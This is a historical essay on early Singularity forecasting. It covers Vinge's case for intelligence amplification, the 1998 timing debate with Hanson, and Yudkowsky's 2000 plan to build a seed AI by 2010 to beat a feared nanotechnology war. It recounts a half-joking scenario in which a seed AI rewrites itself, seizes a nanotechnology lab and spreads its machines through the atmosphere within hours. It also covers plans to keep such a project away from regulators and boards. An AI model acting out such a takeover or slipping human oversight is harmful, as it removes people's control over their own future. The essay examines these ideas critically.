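Vinge's preferred route was intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks and interfaces to make people more capable. He thought it was probably much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wanted people working on networks and interfaces to see that their field could be as important as AI, though he didn't want less AI research.

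Some of his proposals were modest, such as letting teams of one human and one computer enter chess tournaments. He thought this might encourage research on amplification, as computer entrants had encouraged research on AI. Garry Kasparov later developed the idea as "advanced chess". When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he found that Good had suggested such teams too. Vinge also wanted people to use the whole Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this was advancing the fastest of his proposals and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

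Other proposals involved connecting computers to the nervous system. Even a connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to select words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

Amplification suited Vinge because he thought bans were futile. Companies and universities already had good reasons to pay for much of this work, so its supporters wouldn't have to hold competition back. Vinge had hoped to find clearly safer approaches, but he ended up sure only that people should consider the proposals and that "they may give us more options". One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a machine designed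 from scratch might be more benign.

Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) made a better case for amplification in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, presenting it as a way to try for a soft takeoff. Amplification might not slow events, but it could help researchers keep up with them, and the Internet could bring in the judgement of a great many people. Since no one could ban secret military research on amplification, he wanted to encourage public research. In 2010 he still doubted that sudden, extreme amplification would be especially safe, and took some comfort from the possibility that it would be gradual.

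### The 1998 argument about timing

Thirteen of the people Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge's ideas sent comments. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list.

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that the central disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that humanity's descendants, given a billion years, might create superhuman minds and a world that people today can't picture. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the transformed world within a few years after that.

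Vinge expected such speed by analogy with the step from natural selection to human thought. Natural selection has to try everything out in the real world, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers will run such simulations faster still, so he reasoned that progress should jump again. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and he thought the historical record contradicted it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, even though brains ran at the same speed throughout. It hardly accelerated over the following century, when computers became vastly faster.

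The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge in one of the posts Hanson selected from the Extropians email list (1998). Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to affect the overall rate. In a few decades they would do most of it, and their total power might then grow to thousands or millions of times humanity's. With good methods, their ability to solve problems might improve by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even on these assumptions the economy might take about two years to double. That would be astonishingly fast growth, but much slower than a transformation in a few hundred hours.

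Hanson thought Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth, with the same story of a runaway processor that Worley later told. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that no one would expect that time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, made what may be the best objection. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and might not have been able to design it otherwise. The feedback was therefore already part of Moore's law, and so far it had produced only exponential growth. This fits Vinge's belief that engineers had to automate design just to keep the curve from flattening.

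Yudkowsky answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and should not be taken as a realistic scenario. His confidence came from his own abilities. He thought that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Vinge retreated to claiming that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued "for another few years", and that progress afterwards would be harder to understand than past progress. He did rank the possibilities, but warned that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small devices. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people couldn't manage the complexity of software. Amplification tied for third with a gentle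 merging of humanity and its technology. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the 1993 window, unless "surprised if this event occurs" after 2030 allows that it may never occur, which would make the window much less bold than it sounds.

Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". The complaint was largely fair. Vinge had cited a curve and Moravec's estimate for the date and offered an analogy for the speed, but he never turned either into an argument that someone could check step by step.

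The predicted date also depended on which curve one extended. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators, observed that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak. Vinge agreed, but replied that computing power's plausible connection with superhuman intelligence was an objective reason to single it out. That June, Hanson (1998) had instead extended the long history of economic growth in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, and suggested that the world might enter a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. Vinge and Hanson were not dating quite the same event, but changing the curve moved the date by more than a century, while most of the disputes about neurons had moved it by a few decades.

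Yudkowsky's contribution made Vinge uneasy for another reason. Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable, and Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this view. He took that as a reason to be careful, because many successful ideologies had won people over with the same combination of claims, true or not.

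## Eliezer Yudkowsky's target of 2005–2010 and the race with nanotechnology

Vinge gave a range of dates for the Singularity but left others to build it. At the age of 20, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to build it himself by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He had dated the Singularity a few years earlier by extending a computing trend, but he chose this target because he expected nanotechnology to arrive at about that time and people to destroy the world with it.

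### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's trend argument goes back to November 1996, when he was 17. He told the Extropians list that computing power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the computers experience them. He concluded that computing power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

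This is the runaway that Worley's guide later described, with a first doubling of two years instead of 18 months. The second doubling takes one calendar year, the third takes six months, and the whole series adds up to four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in von Foerster's population curve. The argument is alarming even if speed never becomes infinite, because ten doublings make computers about a thousand times faster and finish a day and a half before the four years end.

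Hanson replied with two short objections, one of which was that computing power is not intelligence. A mind running a thousand times as fast would have the same ideas sooner, but not necessarily better ones. Yudkowsky had opened by saying that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones, yet his series measures only speed. He thought speed was enough, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

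Hanson also asked for a justification for switching from calendar years to subjective years, and this objection is more serious. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the time the industry spent building and testing chips. If this work takes just one month of every doubling, no doubling can take less than a month, and computing power never reaches infinity, although it would still eventually grow about four-thousandfold a year.

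Another list member, Eugene Leitl, disputed even Yudkowsky's two-year doubling. He said that memory was hardly getting faster, and that his home computer of two generations earlier had started up in about a second, while his current one took longer.

Years later Yudkowsky partly moved towards Hanson's view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he guessed that if Intel's engineers had far faster computers, the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing speed wasn't what limited their work. This differs from the case he had described in 1996, since the engineers are still human, but he was now asking what limits research, which is what Hanson had wanted to know.

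In the same week as the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay that offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the essay's opening, where Yudkowsky used the series to calculate a date. From the speed of computers, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, he calculated that computers would match the brain in 2021 and, after four more years of doublings, reach infinite power in 2025. He added that he would like to get to the Singularity sooner.

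### From 2035 to 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a reader of the list, pointed out that the predicted date kept getting closer. He remembered it as 2035, when he would be 83, and then as 2025. It had since moved to 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him not to count on escaping the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020. But he said 2025 now seemed "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on it happening by then.

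Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change:

- He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to run a seed AI. He now thought he had worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers wired together.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. To a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the Singularity.
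- He had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to expect a Social Security cheque, and had started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

Part of the shift in dates needed no new information, because the question had changed. Someone who wonders whether to expect a pension wants a year by which the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, while someone with things to finish first wants the earliest year in which it might. A person whose range ran from 2005 to 2020 could honestly answer 2020 to the first question and 2005 to the second.

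The lower brain estimate is a different matter, because it would move the date for anyone who accepted it. Neurons fire slowly, at about 200 times a second by Yudkowsky's figure. He argued that a brain therefore has to use enormous numbers of them in parallel to do in one step what a fast chip could do in several quick ones. A spreadsheet would also need massive parallel hardware if its processor ran at 200 cycles a second, but nobody would conclude that spreadsheets are inherently demanding. This is a good reason to think that a computer could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses. It doesn't say how many fewer, and Yudkowsky didn't show where "three or four orders of magnitude" came from. (He used the same argument twenty years later in his dialogue with an imaginary Moravec.)

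His previous estimate, Yudkowsky told another list member, had been 10^17 operations per second in 2025. He never published the arithmetic connecting the lower estimate to the earlier date, so what follows is a reconstruction. It assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months and that the budget stays the same:

| New estimate (operations per second) | Reduction | Doublings saved | Years saved | New date |
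|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 15 | 2010 |
| 10^13 | 10,000 times | 13.3 | 20 | 2005 |

The result matches the plan's target range exactly, with 2008 near the middle, but it depends heavily on the doubling time. With a two-year doubling time, which Yudkowsky had used in 1996, the same reduction gives 1998 to 2005, and the first part of that range had already passed when he announced the target.

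The match with the target is almost certainly a coincidence, because Yudkowsky seems to have lowered the brain estimate at least two months after setting the target. He published the target in January 2000. That March, in a message about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky (2000) asked for a computer with 10^21 operations per second, which he said would give him "a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed". Dividing by ten thousand gives 10^17 for one human, so he was apparently still using the old estimate.

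Yudkowsky gave the old estimate to Samantha Atkins, a list member who had asked where she could find the write-up, staffing plan, funding and peer review. He replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. He felt responsible only for choosing the best argument he could find and making his best guess from it, "whether peer-reviewed or not". With 2008 seven years away, the Institute still had to get its tax exemption. Yudkowsky would then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, and the Institute would look for money and engineers.

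### A deadline taken from nanotechnology

The 2008 date in that exchange was a forecast, while the plan set a target, and Yudkowsky was clear about the difference. When he began writing the plan in June 1999, he remarked that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". On New Year's Day 2000, he told the list in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that the target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". In the plan itself he called 2010 "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play" and denied that it was the most likely year for AI to arrive.

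He reached the deadline by a method he called navigation, which meant choosing between futures instead of predicting one. A navigator gives each possible future a value, estimates how likely it would be after each available action, and picks the action with the highest total:

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action) × (value of the future)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 percent and 45 percent. The second action therefore lowers the chance of nanowar by ten percentage points and the chance of a Singularity by five. It is better as long as nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good, with both compared to what would happen otherwise. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done this arithmetic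 for a real decision. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky said history had only two final outcomes, which he called "attractors". Humanity would win if at least one mind greater than human had enough power to prevent catastrophe, and lose if something killed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Civilisation would keep changing, through any number of wars and recoveries, until it reached one of these outcomes. Yudkowsky's best guess was that "the issue will be settled now".

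To see which technologies could still affect the result, he gave each one a date in "CRNS time". The letters stand for Current Rate No Singularity, and a CRNS date is the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other listed technologies came first. These were his figures:

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
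| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices joining a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children, old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading for nearly everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would lead to war, and it comes first in the table, so it set the deadline. To meet it, AI would have to arrive about ten years ahead of its own CRNS date. He thought this was possible because people could easily put more money and effort into AI. Uploading would have to arrive thirty years early and was much harder to speed up, so he called that basically impossible. Some people on the list would have preferred a Singularity that started from human minds. He told them it would be irrational to obstruct AI for that reason, because a fight between the two camps would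 make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

The 2020 date for AI was not based on a computing trend either. When someone asked about it in September 1999, Yudkowsky said AI researchers would take that long "to think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

### How to gain ten years

Yudkowsky thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build, so he wanted a whole industry to do most of the work, as quickly as others had recently built the Web. He worked backward from the seed AI he had described in 1998, asking what would have to exist before it. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he noted that he might be able to map the full path.

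The path begins with two pieces of free, open-source software. Flare was to be a programming language that stored programs and data as XML, a format that other programs can easily read and annotate. Aicore was to be a framework for applications that needed some reasoning. A developer would write a module describing one domain, such as a company's cash flow, and Aicore would supply general skills like planning and prediction. Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in games and chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt so far at an artificial mind.

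The first products would be modest tools for finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. If they saved companies enough money, the companies would pay to improve them, and copies of the AI around the world would pool what they learned. Eventually the AI would understand Flare so well that it could translate any program into it and then into fast machine code. It could then do the same to its own code. Yudkowsky expected this to produce only superb optimisation, because he thought a Singularity also required a "spark of creativity". A final research project would supply that by rebuilding the best version of Aicore as a true seed AI and running it on a supercomputer.

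Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, with one developer on Flare and himself on Aicore. He didn't yet have a publishable description of Flare, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for discussing it at all. McCarthy had listed Einsteins and a fraction of a Manhattan Project among the things AI needed. Yudkowsky hoped that it now needed only another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler, and he aspired to be the Drexler.

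Moore's law appears in the plan as something for the project to protect. Yudkowsky noticed that the cost of a chip factory kept doubling while customers were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new machine. If customers stopped buying, manufacturers couldn't afford the next factory. He hoped AI programs would give people a reason to keep upgrading. Vinge later described the same danger, but Yudkowsky had made preventing it part of the project's work.

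He dropped most of this plan within a year. After co-founding the Singularity Institute, he added a note calling much of it obsolete. A private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and an industry might not be needed. He kept the dates, however. Garfinkel quotes a 2001 forecast that the AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

Building an AI first would help only if the AI could then deal with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky described how this might happen most clearly in *>H: The next 100 months*, a half-joking "hoped-for timeline" from October 1999. In it, the Institute borrows the world's spare computing power on 8 January 2008 and starts a seed AI. At nine in the morning the AI begins rewriting itself wholesale. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by eleven its machines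 are reproducing throughout the atmosphere. The Singularity follows at two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic". The AI gets nanotechnology before any army does, so no one can use it to fight a war.

### Why nanotechnology meant war

Many people who worried about nanotechnology feared "grey goo", machines that copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them. Yudkowsky thought deliberate war was far more likely and far deadlier. Billy Brown, another member of the list, pointed out that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, was working on defences. Yudkowsky granted that defensive machines might stop an accident, but he expected weapons to beat them "every single time".

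In January 1999 Yudkowsky also argued that deterrence wouldn't work with nanotechnology as it had with nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers can usually watch one another build arsenals over years, each can retaliate after an attack, and none has much to gain from using its weapons. A country could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation, so its rivals might get little warning. Nanotechnology would be better suited to a first strike, so the victim might be unable to retaliate. The attacker would also stand to gain more. A nuclear power that saw such weapons coming would have a reason to attack while its own missiles were still useful, so war could begin before anyone had built a nanoweapon.

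That August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Zyvex, a company trying to build molecular machines, succeeded. He thought the US government would confiscate the technology and then either conquer the world or keep the secret. If the secret got out, somebody would try a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He wasn't sure how events would unfold but expected either a dictatorship or a nanowar. In the plan he again admitted that he found the details hard to picture, which fits poorly with the confidence of his conclusion.

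Yudkowsky (1999) thought slow progress in nanotechnology would make things worse. If someone suddenly had a mature version, they could take over the world "without much fuss", whereas early, primitive versions would give several competitors half-finished weapons and reasons to use them. By September he had concluded that if Zyvex got there first, he would favour "their immediately conquering the world" to keep the technology from everyone else, as he thought somebody should have done with nuclear weapons. A list member answered that people who wanted to take over the world for protection scared him more than anything else about the future.

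*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, was the only analysis of the subject that Yudkowsky called even "halfway sane". Gubrud thought molecular manufacturing would undermine deterrence. Self-copying factories would let a country multiply its arsenal quickly and cheaply, so each rival would have to start building as soon as another did. With so many secret and untested weapons around, no government could be sure that its nuclear forces would still deter attack.

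But Gubrud did not support a deadline of 2010. He wrote that there was no race to build assemblers (the basic machines of nanotechnology) because "no one is even close", and that it would be foolish to expect a small team to succeed soon. He thought that the task would take a few decades, that a serious effort would cost billions of dollars, and that several countries would probably succeed at about the same time. He expected nuclear weapons to keep deterring attack until nanotechnology was very refined. He wanted arms control with inspections and, eventually, a shared international security system. He also warned that military production run entirely by advanced AI would be just as destabilising, so he saw danger in the technology Yudkowsky proposed as the solution.

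Yudkowsky's proposed rescue by AI avoids this problem only if no army controls the AI and it uses its power well. He wanted precautions in its goals, but he also wrote that, with extinction so close, people couldn't "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. This is the most worrying conclusion he drew from the nanotechnology deadline, because a badly designed AI might itself kill everyone.

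Some on the list thought that nanotechnology would remove reasons for war as well as add weapons. When Yudkowsky called the effort to prevent a nanowar hopeless in the long run, one of them proposed settling China's dispute over Taiwan by building a second Taiwan, moving the population there and giving China the original. It seems unlikely that either side would have accepted, but the proposer was trying to work out what governments would want once they could make almost anything. Yudkowsky's scenarios mostly skip that question.

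### Where 2010 came from

The target therefore depends on the nanotechnology date. In 1995 *Wired* quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology for 2015. Yudkowsky "guesstimated" his own dates from expert opinions, adjusted for developments since then, rather than calculating them from a model. He gave even odds for 2012, a 65 percent chance for 2007 to 2015, and a 95 percent chance for 2002 to 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds year to 2010 or earlier.

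Yudkowsky knew of a trend he could have extended. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he recalled a graph of the smallest pieces of material that people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He set it aside because researchers had already spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms, and because the right protein design might produce nanotechnology overnight. These are fair reasons to doubt the graph but weaker reasons to choose 2010, since moving single atoms around a surface is far from building weapons in bulk, and nobody had found such a protein design.

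Yudkowsky's target depended much more on the nanotechnology date than on the AI date. If he had trusted the graph, he would have expected AI in 2020 and nanotechnology in 2035, so AI would have come first by fifteen years without anyone hurrying. If he had changed only the AI date, to 2030, the target would still have been 2010, and the project would have had to bring AI forward by twenty years instead of ten.

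Even if his dates were right, meeting the target would not have been very safe. A team that finished in 2010 would have had an even chance of losing the race, since the odds were even that nanotechnology would arrive by then. The older curve left a 35 percent chance that it would arrive outside 2007 to 2015. If half of that fell before 2007, and the whole curve then moved two years earlier, the chance of nanotechnology arriving before 2005 was still roughly one in six. So he had good reason to prefer the earlier target, though 2005 was only five years away and the only helpers he could point to were "at least three potential part-time volunteers".

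Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast as a clear failure and understands that it was a substantial part of the case for founding the Institute. The plan supports the link to the founding, because in it Yudkowsky proposed the Institute as a way to win this race. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked his examples to show poor forecasting, and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 and has since disowned his early work. Yudkowsky's age matters less to this history than to a judgment of him, because the Institute's founders acted on the forecast anyway.

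### If nanotechnology came first

By the time he wrote the plan, Yudkowsky feared that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, which made success "damned tenuous". So he also planned for losing the race.

Yudkowsky's first priority was to keep some people alive, most likely in a space station that could support them indefinitely, let them grow into a society, and stay away from the fighting. It had to be in place before the armies had nanotechnology. He proposed designing the station in advance so that builders could launch it soon after the breakthrough, though for the moment he would have settled for a paper on what it would need. He put the survival of the species above any individual's, including his own, because he was sure that if any intelligent beings survived, one of them would eventually code an AI.

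Nuclear war worried Yudkowsky less, since he expected it to set civilisation back by ten to fifty years without killing everyone. Brown thought the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology would probably recover faster than the Internet, which would make the second race harder than the first. He suggested storing AI knowledge in Australia, along with a time capsule built to last a thousand years.

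He also considered using nanotechnology to improve people in an emergency, by attaching tiny devices to their neurons until someone became clever enough to finish the AI. But machines that work safely inside a body are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would come first. A gentler proposal was to train people, with the help of brain scans, to notice when they were rationalising. Desperate governments might trust such people with nanotechnology. He gave this only a "fringe probability", but thought people with this training would be nice to have anyway.

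The fallback he rated highest was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance and wait for nanocomputers, whose enormous speed would make up for the program's lack of intelligence, much as Deep Blue had made up for its lack of insight by searching more moves than Kasparov. In the message of March 2000, written to someone working to prevent a nanowar, he said he needed at least 10^17 operations per second and 10^14 bytes of memory, and probably ten thousand times that speed and a hundred times that memory. He also needed the war not to start until "at least a couple of years" after nanocomputers were invented.

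This fallback weakens the case for the deadline. CRNS dates ignore how each technology would speed up the others, so nanotechnology in 2010 and AI in 2020 appear ten years apart. If nanotechnology soon leads to nanocomputers, and nanocomputers soon lead to AI, the dangerous gap lasts only a few years. Postponing the war by those few years would then help about as much as bringing AI forward by ten. Yudkowsky told his correspondent that preventing nanowar was hopeless in the long run, but this plan needed only a short delay. The inspections and agreements that Gubrud proposed might have provided one.

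## How the 2010 plan treated governments, the public and academia

Yudkowsky's preferred fallback needed a delay of only a few years between the first nanocomputers and a nanowar. Governments were the obvious choice to arrange one, but he didn't ask them to. In the plan, he hoped that politicians would leave the project alone and that the public wouldn't argue about it, and he doubted that it was worth telling academic AI researchers. Most of the reasons he gave would have applied just as well to a deadline a century away, so having only ten years doesn't seem enough to explain his approach.

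### "Don't meddle"

One of the rules of navigation at the end of the plan is "Don't meddle". Yudkowsky meant that people working towards the Singularity shouldn't let politics or sociology distract them, however enthusiastic or indignant they felt. He took the rule from Dan Clemmensen, the systems architect who had guessed in 1998 that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Clemmensen held that the existing social system was good enough to carry technology to the Singularity. He thought a modest reform would hardly change the date, and the upheaval from a radical one would probably delay it, even if the new system worked better.

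Under Clemmensen's maxim, politics matters only through its effect on when the Singularity arrives. But Yudkowsky was also trying to reduce the chance of a nanowar, and a treaty on nanotechnology might have done that without changing when AI arrived. The maxim is therefore a poor reason to ignore such a treaty.

He expected many people to react badly to the idea of a Singularity, and he wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to avoid its effects if it passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He had already dropped a plan to run the final AI on computers all over the Internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

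He therefore preferred a quiet project. He wrote that the easiest path would involve rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians" and no fad television programmes about the Singularity. He doubted this was achievable, because the idea was powerful enough to spread without him. But if the project could finish without becoming a "public policy" issue, he thought that maybe it should. He would start preparing the general public only when he had to, or when he was sure he could withstand a public row.

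He didn't propose lying to anyone. He thought an introductory article could leave out the most shocking parts, as long as readers who went on to the full account wouldn't feel deceived. The full account was on the Web, along with the plan to avoid attention. He noticed that this left "the average guy" out of a decision about everyone's future, but called the question "somewhat moot", since everyone would find out eventually. That is a weak answer, because finding out about a decision doesn't give people a say in it.

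Yudkowsky also distrusted politics inside the Institute. In his "nightmare scenario", the AI is nearly ready to run when the board of directors loses its nerve, or starts demanding unworkable rules like those in Asimov's stories. He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. He asked why, if the AI's goals were a political question that Singularitarians could vote on, the board or the government shouldn't decide them. He thought the question showed how absurd a vote would be, but plenty of people would have answered that the government should decide. His safeguard was that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". That addresses deliberate destruction but not honest mistakes, which he admitted the engineers might make.

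### Academic AI and peer review

Yudkowsky thought academic AI was still crippled by ideas from the 1950s, when researchers had needed to believe that very small programs on very slow computers were showing intelligence. He expected to find the talent he needed among cognitive scientists and programmers. He thought university AI departments might have some geniuses, and that it might be worth the effort to tell them what was going on, but he wasn't sure "it'd be worth the controversy".

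He didn't reject academic work in general. The plan includes cognitive science research that he hoped private foundations would fund, and he wanted to attract researchers who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI. He seems to have expected academic AI researchers to argue with him and offer little help.

In January 2001 Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky that she was hearing extravagant claims about "one of the grandest projects of all time" and seeing little substance behind them. She also wanted evidence and peer review for his lowered estimate of the brain's computing power. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that if she liked the argument she could write it up herself and send it to her "local journal", and that he wasn't making a career out of it.

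In that reply, he blamed lack of time for not having started work, but not for skipping peer review. It would have been a poor excuse for that, because he could have submitted a paper and kept working while he waited. The estimate was also well worth checking, since a tenfold error would have moved the hardware date by about five years. A less flattering explanation is that he already trusted his own judgement more than the reviewers'.

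### How much the date explains

The plan does cite lack of time, mostly in passages about business. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a start-up because by the time it had gone public and could turn to its real purpose, "the planet will probably have fried". He worried about patents for the same reason. If somebody patented a method the AI needed, the American patent would last 20 years, and he expected the nanowar to come before it expired. He thought even a five-year patent would be too long for his schedule.

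When Yudkowsky wrote about regulation, publicity and academic AI, he gave reasons other than the deadline. His position on nanotechnology helps show how much the deadline contributed, because there it conflicted with his politics. Anyone racing nanotechnology should welcome a delay to it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked why he hadn't simplified his life by trying to delay nanotechnology. He had instead spoken out against regulating it.

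His reasons were these:

- For everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, somebody else probably felt the reverse. If each camp tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose to people with less foresight.
- If the Western democracies slowed nanotechnology or banned it, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead.
- Fear of technology spreads. A politician whom someone had persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well.
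- People can't trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs. Suppressing one was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires", and the hardware for AI might turn out to depend on nanotechnology.

Only the third reason depends much on a deadline, since regulation of AI would have used up time he didn't think he had. The other reasons would be no stronger or weaker if nanotechnology were expected in 2100.

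Libertarian politics are an alternative explanation, but only a partial one. They probably account for Yudkowsky's tone and for how little he expected of regulators. He traced the Singularitarian movement to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which wanted markets to replace the state, and through it to libertarian science fiction. He described opponents of technology as the one group that everyone in these circles despised. In the plan he wrote that power, in his experience, was something other people used "to screw up your life". But he also wrote that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", and he didn't follow the heritage consistently. He supported stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies once someone had developed them. A few months earlier he had said that if Zyvex developed nanotechnology first, he would favour its conquering the world, a position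 far from libertarian.

Yudkowsky's belief that bans fail explains more. One of the plan's rules is to assume that in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about, so a ban on inventing something fails as soon as one person or country breaks it. Like Vinge's argument from competition, this reasoning doesn't depend on a date, and it allows that a ban could delay the invention by a few years. Yudkowsky thought delay was undesirable anyway. People who might otherwise live would die of old age, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all alive, to survive. Enforcing a delay would also push the work into secret laboratories.

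Yudkowsky's distrust of academic AI explains the remark about controversy but not his attitude to governments. The 2010 date partly explains his treatment of governments, the public and academia. It made political interference look more dangerous, because if AI had to arrive by 2010 to prevent extinction, a regulator who delayed it by three years could kill everyone. It also made political effort look less useful, because a movement for better laws would hardly have begun by then. But Yudkowsky would almost certainly have opposed regulation without the deadline, because he opposed it even where it might have given him more time.

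"Don't meddle" was partly advice for a group that couldn't yet pay two programmers. Yudkowsky allowed that an Institute with between $100 million and $1 billion could "meddle" in things like government hearings on biotechnology, and might set up a sister organisation to lobby.

### A planner who disliked heroics

Much of the plan reads as calm. Yudkowsky wanted a "solid operation" that could survive bad luck without exhausting anybody. He considered a plan solid if it relied on people working at half their maximum effort, a "shoestring operation" if it relied on 90 percent, and unworkable if it relied on 100 percent. He was more impressed by someone whose planning made 16-hour days unnecessary than by someone who worked them. He admitted that the plan relied on extraordinary brilliance, but he tried to avoid relying on extraordinary effort as well.

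He also worried about unemployment. Economies can adapt and people can retrain only so fast, so a seed AI by 2010 implied changes that "could put enormous stresses on the economy". He wanted to bring forward applications that would help people keep up, such as AI teachers, and to avoid speeding up those that would put many people out of work. This was a serious attempt to deal with a side effect of his own schedule, but it isn't clear how it could have succeeded, because companies were supposed to adopt his free software to cut their costs, and he would have had little say over which costs they cut.

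Yudkowsky accepted the legal fees, the board and the wait for tax exemption that came with founding a nonprofit, but he thought a company would be slower, so his choice is weaker evidence of patience than it may seem. Investors would probably insist on keeping the software private, leaving the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor would accept a firm whose real aim was to end the human condition.

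He did want the Institute to be open to inspection by its staff and donors. He planned to publish its accounts and everyone's salary. Engineers would be free to leave with the source code and set up a rival if the board interfered with the AI. These were checks on the directors, but they all gave the engineers more power, and nobody outside the Institute had a comparable check on the engineers.

### The policy section of *Creating Friendly AI*

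By June 2001 the Institute existed, and Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length account of how to make an AI "Friendly", meaning that it would benefit people and not harm them. Its last main section is about policy. The headings there mark regulation and relinquishment (a deliberate decision not to develop a technology) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus.

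He began by arguing that people frightened of one risk may run into a larger one. Suppose one policy has a 95 percent chance of leading to a danger that is 90 percent likely to destroy humanity, and a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger. Another policy is certain to lead to a danger that is 20 percent likely to destroy humanity. The first carries a total risk of 85.5 percent, but he thought people would be drawn to it because it offers some hope of complete safety. The arithmetic is correct, but he also had to show that regulation resembles the first policy.

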